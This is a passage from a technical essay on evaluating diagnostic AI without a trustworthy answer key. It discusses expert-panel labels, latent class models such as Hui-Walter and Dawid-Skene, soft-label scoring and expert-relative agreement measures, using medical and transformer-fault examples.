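Many AI studies use weaker procedures or do not describe the ones they use. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 167 datasets for testing AI on eye images. One person labelled the images in 17% of the datasets, two people in 26%, and three or more in 25%. The studies did not report the number for the rest.

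*Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-4o in Analyzing Oral Mucosal Lesions* used five specialists, who were told to agree unanimously on every image. The researchers kept no individual ratings, so nobody can tell which labels were obvious and which the specialists argued over at length.

Keeping only the easy cases can also make accuracy misleading. *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening* reports accuracies above 99% on images where three specialists had independently agreed. The paper rightly does not use these as its main results. The specialists had found no lesion in 91% of these images, and the AI detected only 10 of the 14 lesions in the "red" category.

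### Agreement without accuracy

Experts can agree because they have all overlooked the same thing. In Cecil and Freedman's study, the first readers included medical professionals, students and AI researchers. They agreed unanimously on 77% of 1,741 passages, and judged all but six of these to have no error. The researchers then used the language model GPT-5 to look for errors, and sent 834 disputed or suspicious passages to new medical experts. In 70% of the comparisons on these passages, a first reader had seen no error where the expert found one.

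Before giving a final answer, the experts also read the comments of whoever had reported an error, which may have influenced some of them. GPT-5 and people each missed errors that the other had caught. A test set based only on the first readers' agreement would have penalised a program for finding real errors.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, recommends labeling such scores as measures of agreement. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) defines a reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether the condition is present. If researchers compare a new test with any other method, the FDA advises them to report "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead of "sensitivity" and "specificity".

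The arithmetic is the same, but it supports a more modest claim. In the hypothetical fleet of 1,000 transformers from the first section, the better adviser has a positive percent agreement of 66% with the reference method, and the imitator has 100%. Both figures are correct, but they don't imply that the imitator is the better diagnostician. An agreement figure also needs to state which procedure's positives are the denominator. In an example table from FDA, two procedures both give a positive result for 44 people. One has 45 positives in total and the other has 51, so the agreement is 98% if 44 is divided by the first total and 86% if it is divided by the second.

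The FDA accepts an expert panel's criteria as a reference standard, provided the panel creates them independently of the new test's results and preferably before anyone collects samples. It also warns against "discrepant resolution", in which researchers recheck only the cases where the new test and the old one disagree, then correct the reference answers. Bustamante and colleagues' review of the tap-changer tree had this flaw.

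The practice is still common in AI studies. In *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* (2026), an AI and non-expert staff extracted facts from stroke patients' records. Six raters then judged a sample of their disagreements, 20 for each of eight variables. Two senior physicians had votes worth 0.7 each, and four medical students had votes worth 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The two physicians often decided the result, because the students could not outvote them when they agreed. Judging only disagreements can suggest whether the AI or the staff are right more often when they differ, but it cannot measure the accuracy of either, because both may be wrong where they agree.

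### One set of answers, two expert keys

Baltay and colleagues' study of knee X-rays shows how much a conclusion can depend on which experts supply the answer key. Students diagnosed the X-rays in two sessions 28 days apart, one with the AI and one without, in random order. In the AI session, they gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's and could then change it. The researchers had chosen the images so that the AI was right on exactly 35 of them according to the original labels.

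The new panel, one radiologist and two trainees, graded every image on a five-point scale without seeing those labels. When they disagreed about whether a knee was healthy, doubtful or diseased, they discussed the image.

| Original label | Panel: healthy | Panel: doubtful | Panel: diseased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy (25 images) | 6 | 14 | 5 |
| Diseased (25 images) | 0 | 9 | 16 |

With the AI's help, accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% under the original labels, and from 78.4% to 80.8% under the panel's labels on the 27 unambiguous images. These results differ in both the labels and the set of images. The table separates the two changes using odds ratios, which divide the odds of a correct answer with the AI by the odds without it. A ratio of 1 means the AI made no difference to the odds.

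| Images scored | Labels | Odds ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | original | 1.23 | 0.002 |
| 27 unambiguous | original | 1.14 | 0.087 |
| 27 unambiguous | panel | 1.16 | 0.178 |
| 23 doubtful | original | 1.37 | below 0.001 |
| All 50 | panel, doubtful counted as healthy | 1.02 | 0.841 |
| All 50 | panel, doubtful counted as diseased | 1.11 | 0.271 |

Dropping the 23 doubtful images lowers the ratio from 1.23 to 1.14 without changing any labels. Changing the labels of the remaining 27 then has almost no effect. So the smaller gain in the main comparison came from dropping images, not from better labels.

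The last two rows show the effect of relabelling alone, since they keep all 50 images. Most of the benefit disappears here too. By the original labels, seeing the AI's answer led students to correct 116 wrong answers on the 23 doubtful images and to change 26 right answers to wrong ones. That net gain of 90 is nearly three quarters of the net gain on all 50 images.

Students did slightly better with the AI on the 27 unambiguous images. By the panel's labels, they changed 61 wrong answers to right ones and 40 right answers to wrong ones, a small gain that was just significant (p = 0.046). A separate test comparing each student's accuracy with and without the AI was also significant. The rise in accuracy without AI help from 60.4% to 78.4% does not mean that the students were better than the original labels suggested. The panel called 21 of the 27 images diseased, so a student who always answered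 "diseased" would have scored 78%.

The new labels had a larger effect on over-reliance, the share of answers in which students went along with a wrong AI. Over-reliance was 15.6% on all 50 images under the original labels. Dropping the doubtful images reduced it to 11.4%, and switching to the panel's labels reduced it further, to 7.8%.

The panel's own reliability was low. Before discussion, Fleiss' kappa was 0.18 for the five grades and 0.38 for healthy versus diseased. It was 0.52 on the 27 unambiguous images, but that figure excludes the images the panel found hardest. The panel also gave higher grades on average than the original labellers, which may reflect a lower threshold for disease rather than better judgement. After discussion, the panel gave different grades to some images that had identical sets of initial ratings, so the same three readers might have produced a different answer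 key if they had met again.

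## The third view: treat the truth as hidden and estimate everyone's error rates

The knee X-ray study by Baltay and colleagues ended with two expert answer keys and no way to tell which was better. Statisticians can avoid choosing between them by using a latent class model. They treat the true state of each case as hidden, assume that every method, expert and AI can make errors, and estimate all the error rates together from the pattern of answers.

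This approach is appealing because the evaluator does not have to trust any rater in advance. If the raters err independently, only the true state can make them agree more often than chance. A rater who often agrees with the others is therefore probably accurate, and one whose answers are unrelated to theirs is probably guessing. Like an expert panel, the model can also cover transformers that nobody will open.

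### The likelihood

Suppose that each rater reports either a fault or no fault. Let p be the prevalence, and let Se and Sp stand for a rater's sensitivity and specificity. For three raters A, B and C, the probability that A and B report a fault and C does not is:

P(fault, fault, sound) = p × Se(A) × Se(B) × (1 − Se(C)) + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp(A)) × (1 − Sp(B)) × Sp(C)

The first half covers faulty units, where A and B are right and C misses the fault. The second covers sound units, where A and B raise false alarms and C is right. Multiplying the raters' probabilities within each half assumes conditional independence.

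For any number of raters, with x = 1 for "fault" and x = 0 for "sound", the formula becomes:

P(all answers) = p × ∏ Se^x (1 − Se)^(1−x) + (1 − p) × ∏ (1 − Sp)^x Sp^(1−x)

The likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all the units. A computer looks for the values of p, Se and Sp that maximize it, that is, the values that make the observed answers most probable.

### How many raters are enough

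The evaluator needs at least as many independent facts as unknowns. With R raters, there are two error rates for each rater plus the prevalence, or 2R + 1 unknowns. The data consist of how often each combination of answers occurs. There are 2^R combinations, but their shares add up to 100%, so only 2^R − 1 are independent. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, set out the count for one population:

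| Raters | Unknowns | Independent facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |

Two raters are too few, even with unlimited data. Imagine a fleet of 1,000 transformers in which methods A and B both report a fault in 223, only A does in 117, only B does in 87, and neither does in 573. All three explanations below fit those counts exactly:

| | Prevalence | A: sensitivity | A: specificity | B: sensitivity | B: specificity |
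|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both err | 30% | 90% | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| A never errs | 34% | 100% | 100% | 66% | 87% |
| B never errs | 31% | 72% | 83% | 100% | 100% |

Software will produce an estimate even when the data can't settle the answer. Masaebi, Azizmohammad Looha and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Neutrophil Gelatinase-Associated Lipocalin and Cystatin C*, fitted a model with five unknowns to two blood tests for kidney disease in 72 patients. They estimated a sensitivity of 91% for one test, with an interval from 87% to 95%. But their counts fit equally well if the other test never errs, in which case the sensitivity is 57%. The interval is also too narrow for the data. Even if all 72 patients had certainly had the disease, a sensitivity of 91% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, not four. The extra precision must have come from assumptions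 in the analysis that the paper does not report.

A second population can make up for the missing rater. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that two tests are enough if they are applied in two populations with different prevalences and each test has the same error rates in both. There are then six unknowns (four error rates and two prevalences) and six independent proportions to estimate them from, three from each population.

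Suppose a newer fleet has 1,000 transformers, of which only 10% are faulty. With the error rates in the table's top row, method A would report a fault in 180 units, and method B would also report a fault in 81 of those. If A never erred, B's sensitivity would have to be 81/180, or 45%, in this fleet and 66% in the older one. That contradicts the assumption that B is equally accurate in both fleets, so the evaluator can reject the explanation that A never errs.

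Hui and Walter's example used two tuberculosis skin tests, the Mantoux and the Tine, given to 555 people in a US school district and 1,322 at a sanatorium.

| | Mantoux | Tine |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated sensitivity | 96.6% | 96.9% |
| Estimated specificity | 99.3% | 98.4% |
| Sensitivity in 362 patients with proven tuberculosis | 97.0% | 96.7% |

The estimated prevalences were 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium. The agreement with the 362 proven cases is encouraging, although those patients came from the same study as the sanatorium data. The example is also easy, because prevalence differs so much between the two populations. Hui and Walter got nearly the same figures for the Tine test by treating the Mantoux as perfect and taking the Tine's false-alarm rate from the school district and its miss rate from the sanatorium.

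### Three methods, step by step

When three raters assess one population, the evaluator can recover the seven unknowns with simple algebra. For example, the evaluator could add a method C in the fleet where 30% of transformers are faulty. A, B and C have sensitivities of 90%, 80% and 70%, and each has a specificity of 90%. The evaluator doesn't know any of these seven values and sees only the first four columns below.

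| A | B | C | Units | Share actually faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fault | fault | fault | 151.9 | 99.5% |
| fault | fault | sound | 71.1 | 91% |
| fault | sound | fault | 44.1 | 86% |
| sound | fault | fault | 23.1 | 73% |
| fault | sound | sound | 72.9 | 22% |
| sound | fault | sound | 63.9 | 11% |
| sound | sound | fault | 60.9 | 7% |
| sound | sound | sound | 512.1 | 0.4% |

Method A flags 34% of units as faulty, B flags 31% and C flags 28%. The evaluator next calculates the covariance of each pair, which is the share of units that both methods flag minus the share they would both flag by chance. The covariance is 0.223 − 0.34 × 0.31 = 0.1176 for A and B, 0.1008 for A and C, and 0.0882 for B and C.

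Define J as sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is how much more often a method flags a faulty unit than a sound one. If errors are independent, then:

covariance of A and B = p(1 − p) × J(A) × J(B)

The same holds for the other pairs. Multiplying two covariances and dividing by the third leaves only one method's J:

0.1176 × 0.1008 / 0.0882 = 0.1344 = p(1 − p) × J(A)²

To separate p from J, the evaluator needs one more number, the third joint moment. For each unit, code "fault" as 1 and "sound" as 0, subtract each method's average (0.34, 0.31 and 0.28) from its answer, and multiply the three differences together. The average of these products over the fleet is 0.028224, and it equals p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) × J(A) × J(B) × J(C). Squaring it and dividing by the product of the three covariances removes every J:

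0.028224² / (0.1176 × 0.1008 × 0.0882) = 0.762 = 1/(p(1 − p)) − 4

So p(1 − p) = 0.21, which gives a prevalence of 0.3 or 0.7. Taking 0.3 for now, J(A)² = 0.1344/0.21 = 0.64, so J(A) = 0.8. The error rates follow from how often A reports a fault:

sensitivity of A = 0.34 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.90

false-alarm rate of A = 0.34 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.10

The same steps give 80% and 70% for the sensitivities of B and C, and 90% for both specificities.

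*Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) extends this approach to any number of classifiers and proves that the estimates approach the true values as the number of cases grows. At least three of the classifiers must do better or worse than chance. If C were guessing, its covariances with A and B would be zero, and the division above would fail.

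The steps also work on real counts from the first section's three radiologists, who read images from 1,692 asbestos workers. The estimated prevalence is 5.4%, and the error rates are the same as those Walter and Irwig found by maximising the likelihood. The estimated sensitivities are 76%, 64% and 75%. Scoring the radiologists against their majority vote would have raised these to 86%, 75% and 84%, because each radiologist's own vote helps to decide what counts as correct.

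But the estimates are imprecise. The standard error of the first radiologist's sensitivity is 11 percentage points, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 98%. Although the study was large, only about 90 of the men had the condition, and all three radiologists reported it in only 34.

### The mirror image

The prevalence of 0.7 fits the counts just as well as 0.3. It turns every J negative and produces a mirror image of the correct solution:

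| | Prevalence | A: sensitivity / specificity | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 30% | 90% / 90% | 80% / 90% | 70% / 90% |
| Mirror image | 70% | 10% / 10% | 10% / 20% | 10% / 30% |

The mirror-image solution swaps the labels "faulty" and "sound", which makes every method nearly always wrong. No amount of data can rule this out, because both solutions predict exactly the same answers, so the evaluator has to bring in outside knowledge. Hui and Walter require the standard test's sensitivity and specificity to add up to more than 100%, while Jaffe and colleagues assume that more than half of the classifiers do better than chance. Lim and colleagues' web tool excludes specificities below 40% by default.

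### Many fault types

A transformer diagnosis is rarely a choice between only two answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, gave a method for any number of categories. Each rater has a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true state and a column for each possible answer. The row for D1, for example, gives the probabilities that the rater will call a low-energy discharge D1, D2, T1 and so on. The computer estimates these tables in a loop:

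1. Guess each unit's true state, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and work out the prevalence of each fault and every rater's confusion matrix.
3. Use those figures to recalculate the probability of each possible state for each unit. The probability of D1 is proportional to the prevalence of D1 times each rater's probability of giving its actual answer when the fault is D1.
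4. Return to step 2, counting each unit partly under every state according to these probabilities, and repeat until the figures stop changing.

For the three methods above, the loop goes as follows:

| | Prevalence | Sensitivity of A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote as the first guess | 29.0% | 92.0% | 84.8% | 75.5% |
| After one reweighting | 29.0% | 90.8% | 82.3% | 72.2% |
| At the end | 30.0% | 90.0% | 80.0% | 70.0% |

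Only A flagged 72.9 of the units, so the majority vote counts them as sound. The first reweighting gives each of them a 14% chance of being faulty, which rises to 22% by the final round. Dawid and Skene describe this procedure, expectation-maximisation (EM), as slow but sure. Each round improves the fit, but the process can stop at a solution that is better than similar ones without being the best overall, so analysts should run it from several different starting guesses.

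In one of their examples, five anaesthetists rated patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale, and one of them rated each patient three times. The model for this example has 60 error rates and three prevalences. Walter and Irwig warn that estimates of so many quantities are likely to be very unstable unless the sample is very large.

When a method returns no diagnosis, the simplest approach is to give "unresolved" its own column in the confusion matrix. The matrix doesn't have to be square, so Doernenburg can have a single "thermal fault" column even though the true states include T1, T2 and T3.

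An unresolved result can be informative. The IEEE version of the Rogers method has no row for low-energy discharges, so it probably fails to return a diagnosis more often for D1 faults than for T3 faults. Suppose it returned no diagnosis for 60% of D1 faults and 15% of T3 faults. An unresolved result would then multiply the odds of D1 against T3 by four, and an analyst who treated the result as missing would lose that evidence. Treating a result as missing is better when the failure is unrelated to the fault, as when a laboratory loses a sample.

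*A General Latent Class Model for Performance Evaluation of Diagnostic Tests* (Pereira, Louzada and colleagues, 2012) uses unclear results in another way. It evaluates six tests for Chagas disease, a parasitic infection, in 90 blood donors, and treats the 30 whose original screening was inconclusive as a separate group with its own prevalence. An engineer could likewise use oil samples that the Rogers method cannot resolve as Hui and Walter's second population. But the approach requires each method to be equally accurate in both groups, and those samples tend to lie near the borders between faults, where other methods may also be less accurate.

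The number of unknowns grows quickly. With six fault codes and an unresolved column, each method has 36 free error rates. Seven methods have 252, and the five free prevalences bring the total to 257. Wajid and colleagues had only 22 transformers. Merging the codes into thermal faults, discharges and partial discharges would still leave 65 unknowns.

Physical knowledge can further reduce the number of error rates to estimate. Walter and Irwig describe a study of heart-transplant biopsies that graded organ rejection on a four-point scale. The researchers argued that a biopsy could not look worse than the patient's true condition, so they set six of the 12 error rates to zero. The analyst also needs some information about which fault code belongs to which hidden class, because without it, all 720 ways of matching six codes to six classes fit the data equally well.

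### Adding the AI

The evaluator adds the AI to the model as one more rater, with its own confusion matrix. If the model already has three other raters, the AI adds two unknowns and eight new facts in the two-state case, which leaves six facts to spare. The evaluator can use these to test whether the model fits the data, although Walter and Irwig note that this test may have little power to detect a problem.

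In the first section's hypothetical fleet, the better adviser detected 95% of faults but scored only 66% against a weaker reference method. With a third rater whose errors were independent of the other two raters' errors, the model could recover the 95% figure, unless the AI had learned to copy one of the other raters.

The AI does not have to diagnose every sample. Dawid and Skene's model extends easily to incomplete ratings, according to the user's guide for the statistical software Stan, so an evaluator can include old samples that only the engineers assessed. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) treats each language model, or each wording of the prompt, as a separate rater. It recommends the Dawid–Skene model when there are at least three raters and kappa is below 0.6. For two AI systems without a third rater, *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data*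 (2024) applies Hui and Walter's method and suggests using different data centres or databases as the two populations. Two utilities' fleets could also serve as the two populations.

An evaluator should read the AI's error rates directly from its estimated confusion matrix. Scoring the AI against the statistical model's most likely diagnosis for each unit can bias the result, because the AI's own vote has already influenced that diagnosis. In the three-method example, this would give C a sensitivity of 75.5% instead of 70%. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) combines four AI readers of administrative texts and deals with a similar problem. To find out what a reader contributes, it refits the model without that reader, because deleting only the reader's own answers would leave its votes in the combined estimate.

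### Using what people already know

In the Bayesian version, the analyst states in advance which values of each unknown are plausible, then uses the data to update these beliefs. The analyst usually describes a sensitivity with a beta distribution, whose two parameters work roughly like counts of earlier successes and failures. If inspectors had opened 20 arcing transformers and a method had recognised 16, an analyst who began with no opinion could use a beta distribution with parameters 17 and 5. Its average is 77%, which a few hundred new cases could still change substantially.

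Priors can supply information that the data lack, but they can also determine the answer. Lim and colleagues assumed that culture never gives a false positive for melioidosis, a strong prior that they justified by noting that the bacterium is rarely a contaminant. They fitted six models under this assumption. Each combined culture with two of four antibody tests and allowed those two tests to err together in infected patients. Estimated prevalence ranged from 53% to 64%, compared with 37% by culture alone, and the estimated sensitivity of culture ranged from 58% to 71%. The conclusion that culture misses many cases therefore holds for every pair of antibody tests, but it still depends on the prior.

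### Two medical applications

River blindness (onchocerciasis) is a parasitic disease spread by blackflies. Health programmes treat whole communities for it and need reliable tests to decide when to stop. The older reference test looks for parasites in snips of skin and misses many light infections. In *Assessing diagnostic accuracy of onchocerciasis rapid diagnostic tests*, Norman, Bassabi-Alladjie and colleagues (2026) compared three rapid antibody tests without treating any of them as the right answer. They pooled results from 3,040 people in Mozambique, Ghana and Benin, and assumed that each test was equally accurate in all three countries while prevalence varied.

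The researchers gave the two new tests flat priors. For the established test, SD BIOLINE, they tried the manufacturer's figures, less favourable results from earlier field research, and no prior information.

| Test | Sensitivity, manufacturer's prior | Sensitivity, field prior | Sensitivity, no prior | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD BIOLINE | 90.1% | 87.0% | 92.7% | 98.0–98.1% |
| DDTD | 87.6% | 86.6% | 88.4% | 98.7–98.7% |
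| GADx | 92.4% | 92.0% | 92.8% | 98.6–98.8% |

The World Health Organization asks for a sensitivity of at least 89% and a specificity of at least 99.8% before a programme relies on a test to decide when to stop treatment. The probability that SD BIOLINE met the sensitivity target ranged from 5% to 96%, depending mainly on the prior, so the data did not settle whether it did. But all three tests fell short of the specificity target under every prior. In a community where 1% of people had been exposed, GADx would give 10 to 14 false positives and about nine true positives per 1,000 people.

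Norman and colleagues acknowledge that people with few antibodies may test negative on several tests. They expect these shared errors to make the tests look better than they are, so the finding that none reaches the specificity target should still hold.

In a different use of the model, *Bayesian Latent Class Models in Malaria Diagnosis* (Gonçalves, Subtil and colleagues, 2012) analysed 3,317 blood samples from a household survey in São Tomé and Príncipe. Each sample had a rapid test, a microscope examination (the usual reference standard) and a PCR test for the malaria parasite's DNA. The researchers grouped people by age and whether they had a fever.

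For children under five without a fever, microscopy found only an estimated 50.5% of infections (interval 38% to 63%). The rapid test had an estimated sensitivity of 95% and specificity of 94%. With microscopy as the answer key, the rapid test's specificity in this group would have been 89%.

The raw counts support the estimate for microscopy. In these children, microscopy was positive in 20 of the 44 samples that were positive on both the rapid test and PCR, compared with 22 of 24 in young children with a fever. Children with a fever probably have more parasites in their blood, which makes the infection easier to see. A test's sensitivity can therefore differ greatly between populations, but Hui and Walter's method assumes it is the same. A comparison of an old transformer fleet with a new one could fail in the same way if the old fleet's faults were more advanced and produced more gas.

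### Which state has the model found?

Nobody appears to have published a latent class analysis of the methods for interpreting transformer gas data. Running seven methods on the same gas readings would be a poor way to do it, because their errors would probably be related. Hui and Walter consider it reasonable to assume independent errors for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. A better study might combine one gas method with an electrical test and an acoustic sensor.

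Even in a well-designed study, the model finds the grouping that best explains the raters' answers, which may not be the fault the operator cares about. Janes and Pepe conclude in *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) that researchers cannot interpret the estimates without a clear clinical definition of the disease and knowledge of how it produces the test results. In an earlier working paper, *Insights into Latent Class Analysis* (Pepe and Janes, 2005), they went further and cautioned against using the approach in practice.

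In the river blindness study, the hidden state depends on the tests. All three tests detect antibodies, which can appear a year or two before parasites show up in the skin, so the hidden state is closer to "has been exposed" than to "carries parasites now". When Norman and colleagues changed the rule for a positive DDTD result, the estimated sensitivity of GADx fell from 92.0% to 89.9%, even though no GADx result had changed.

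Gas from a leaking tap changer could cause a more serious mistake. Suppose that in a fleet of 1,000 transformers, 100 have a damaging arc and another 100 have sound windings but acetylene from a leak. Three methods each flag 90% of both groups and 5% of the other 800, and their errors are otherwise independent. The model would fit perfectly. It would estimate that 20% of the fleet has the hidden state and that each method detects it with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

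| | As the model reads it | For damaging arcs |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 20% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 95% | 86% |
| Share of flagged units with the condition | 82% | 41% |

The model has correctly estimated how well the methods detect acetylene. An operator who assumed the hidden state was arcing would believe twice as many alarms as they should. Data from more transformers would make the estimates more precise but would not correct this mistake.

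Faults also do not always fall into separate classes. Hot spots can have any temperature, and the borders at 300 and 700 °C are conventions. *AGORA* (2026), which proposes a method for combining scores from language models, proves that if the hidden quantity is continuous, the Dawid–Skene model has an error that no amount of data can remove.

### Anchoring the model with inspections

Defenders of latent class models can answer that the evaluator should inspect some transformers and include the findings. For an uninspected transformer, the likelihood adds up the probabilities for every possible state. For an inspected one, the analyst keeps only the term for the state that the inspectors found. If they found overheating but could not tell how hot it had been, the analyst keeps only the terms for all the thermal faults. These findings show which hidden class is which, rule out the mirror-image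 solution and add direct evidence about each rater's errors.

A few inspections would expose the tap-changer problem. All three methods flag about 146 units in that fleet, and the unanchored model treats nearly all of them as having the fault. If the utility opened ten of them, it would expect to find about five with arc damage and five with leaks. The analyst would then know that the model needed a separate class for leaks and a rater that could recognise them, such as a test of the seal between the oil compartments.

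How the utility chooses units matters less than it does for a simple accuracy score. If it chooses them using only the raters' recorded answers, the model already accounts for the selection. As with Begg and Greenes' correction, this fails if engineers also consider something unrecorded, such as a strange noise.

Inspected cases must also be included in the likelihood to have their full effect. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combined the labels of two language models and used 400 human labels to set the starting values for the EM loop. With only two raters, many solutions fit the data equally well, so the starting values and the priors largely determine which one the loop reaches. Keeping the 400 labels in the likelihood as known cases would have helped rule out wrong solutions in every round.

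The inspected cases in the IEC TC 10 database are convenient anchors for transformers because anyone can run the interpretation methods and an AI on their gas readings. But Duval and the developers of AI tools have already worked with such cases, so the triangle and the AI could make fewer errors on these anchors than on new transformers, and the model would apply the lower error rates to every other unit. A utility would get a fairer result from its own recent inspections if it kept them out of the AI's training data.

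## The fourth view: keep the disagreement in the score

A latent class model treats the true fault as hidden but still assumes there is exactly one. The fourth view is that the answer key should record disagreement between competent judges, for example when some diagnose a low-energy discharge (D1) and others a high-energy one (D2).

Supporters of this view object to single labels because they discard information. Suppose five engineers all diagnose D1 in one transformer but split three to two between D1 and D2 in another. A majority vote gives both transformers the same label. An AI that reports D1 with complete confidence both times gets full marks, and one that warns that the second transformer's fault might be D2 gets no credit for the warning.

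Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) prove a related result in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. If an AI's score in each case is the share of annotators it agrees with, the highest-scoring AI possible always gives the majority's answer, whether the majority was 51% or 99%.

Medicine has cases much like T-18, in which the diagnostic methods conflict. *The problem with the 'truth'* discusses endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere. Scans, surgeons' reports and tissue samples often disagree about it. The paper suggests building that disagreement into the label. If three radiologists read an ultrasound sign differently, the label would record the distribution of their readings instead of a forced consensus. Evaluators often leave disputed cases out instead. In *An artificial intelligence model of whole-slide pathology specimens*,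 six specialists classified skin samples as either a cancer or another kind of growth, and the researchers excluded three-three splits when calculating accuracy for each class.

### Soft labels and how to score against them

A soft label gives each possible answer a weight, and the weights add up to 100%. The AI likewise has to give a probability for each fault instead of naming one. A common way to compare the two is to add up the squared differences:

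score = Σ (AI's probability − label's weight)²

A score of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. When the label puts all its weight on one fault, this is the Brier score, which meteorologists use for weather forecasts.

Because the Brier score squares the differences, an AI gets its best expected score by reporting the probabilities it believes. Suppose an AI considers D1 60% likely and D2 40% likely, and those figures are right. If it reports them, its average score is 0.48. If it reports D1 with certainty, it scores 0 when D1 is the fault and 2 when it is not, which gives a worse average of 0.8.

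The logarithmic score, −Σ weight × ln(probability), also rewards honesty but penalizes overconfidence more severely. If the AI assigns zero probability to a fault that has any weight in the label, the score is infinitely bad.

### Two AIs and the loose bolts

For the transformer with loose bolts, the simple key gas rule gave partial discharge (PD), Doernenburg gave arcing, and the IEC ratios and the Duval triangle both gave D1. The Rogers method left the sample unresolved. The evaluator has to choose how to turn these answers into a soft label. The table below leaves Rogers out and splits Doernenburg's vote equally between D1 and D2, because that method does not distinguish them.

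One AI reports D1 with 100% certainty. A more cautious one gives 50% to D1, 30% to D2 and 20% to PD. Lower scores are better.

| Weighting of the methods | PD | D1 | D2 | Certain AI | Cautious AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 25% | 62.5% | 12.5% | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| By published accuracy on IEC TC 10 | 15% | 73% | 12% | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| IEC ratios and triangle count double | 17% | 75% | 8% | 0.10 | 0.11 |
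| Only methods that separate D1 from D2 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.00 | 0.38 |

The cautious AI wins under the first two weightings and the certain AI under the last two, even though the weight on D1 changes by only two percentage points between the second and third rows. Under the logarithmic score, the certain AI would lose in the third row too, because it gave PD and D2 zero probability.

D1 is probably also the best description of what the inspectors found, so equal weighting gives the better score to the AI that was less sure of the right answer. But one transformer cannot show whether the other AI's certainty was justified. Suppose both AIs gave these forecasts for many similar transformers, and the faults other than D1 were D2 and PD in a ratio of three to two. The certain AI would then need to be right more than 75% of the time to have the better average Brier score.

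### Measuring the AI against the spread of opinion

Other measures do not need a probability from the AI. They compare how much it disagrees with experts to how much the experts disagree with each other. Daks, Lovchinsky and colleagues proposed an early measure of this kind in *Discrepancy Ratio*, with medical images as a leading example.

*How to Evaluate Medical AI* (Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues, 2025) defines two such measures, the relative precision and relative recall of algorithmic diagnostics (RPAD and RRAD). Each doctor and each AI lists up to k possible diagnoses for a patient. For any two of them, precision is the share of all k × k pairs of diagnoses that match, averaged over patients. Recall is the share of patients for whom at least one diagnosis on one list matches one on the other. When k = 1, both equal the percentage agreement.

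The relative measure divides the AI's agreement with the experts by the experts' agreement with each other:

RPAD = [(1 − H) × highest AI–expert precision + H × average AI–expert precision] / [(1 − H) × lowest expert–expert precision + H × average expert–expert precision]

RRAD has the same form, with recall in place of precision. The evaluator chooses H, the "hardness", between 0 and 1. At H = 1, a result above 1 means the AI agrees with the experts more than they agree with each other. At H = 0, the AI only has to agree with its closest expert more than the two most discordant experts agree with each other, which is a very easy test.

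Kopanichuk and colleagues used 360 written consultations, in which one person acted as the patient and another expert or a language model asked the questions. Seven resident physicians and eight language models each gave three diagnoses for every consultation. These are some of the results at H = 1:

| Model | RPAD, first diagnosis | RRAD, three diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.15 | 1.16 |
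| GPT-4o | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.88 | 1.11 |
| Llama-405B | 0.88 | 0.92 |

Kopanichuk and colleagues do not consider the difference between the top models meaningful. They also found that doctors' agreement with each other varied much more from pair to pair than a given model's agreement with doctors did from one doctor to another. Scoring against a single doctor could therefore change a result considerably.

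A score above 1 does not show that an AI diagnoses better than doctors. Four methods gave a diagnosis for the loose bolts. If "arcing" counts as a match for D1, three of the six pairs of methods agree, or 50%. An AI that reports D1 agrees with three of the four methods, or 75%, so its relative score is 1.5. It could get this score by choosing the most common diagnosis among the methods, with no knowledge of transformers. In half of the consultations, the person playing the patient was acting out a known disease. That disease could have provided an independent check, but RPAD and RRAD do not use it.

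These measures also depend on deciding when two diagnoses match. The doctors and models wrote their diagnoses in free text, so the researchers trained a program to match them. It was 98% accurate, with precision and recall of about 90%. Those figures imply that only about a tenth of the test pairs were matches, so labelling every pair "different" would have been about 90% accurate. Fault codes largely avoid this problem, although the evaluator still has to decide whether "arcing" matches D1.

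### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues devised a test of whether an AI could stand in for one of the experts. It needs at least three experts and, in most cases, 50 to 100 examples.

1. Leave out one expert.
2. For each example, measure how well the AI agrees with the remaining experts and how well the omitted expert agrees with them.
3. Calculate how often the AI does at least as well as the omitted expert, and how often the expert does at least as well as the AI. Ties count for both.
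4. Test whether the AI's figure is significantly higher than the expert's figure minus an allowance, ε.
5. Repeat for every expert, correcting for the number of tests. The AI passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The AI's "average advantage probability" is the average of its figures in step 3. This is the chance that the AI does at least as well as a randomly chosen expert, and Calderon and colleagues recommend it for comparing AIs.

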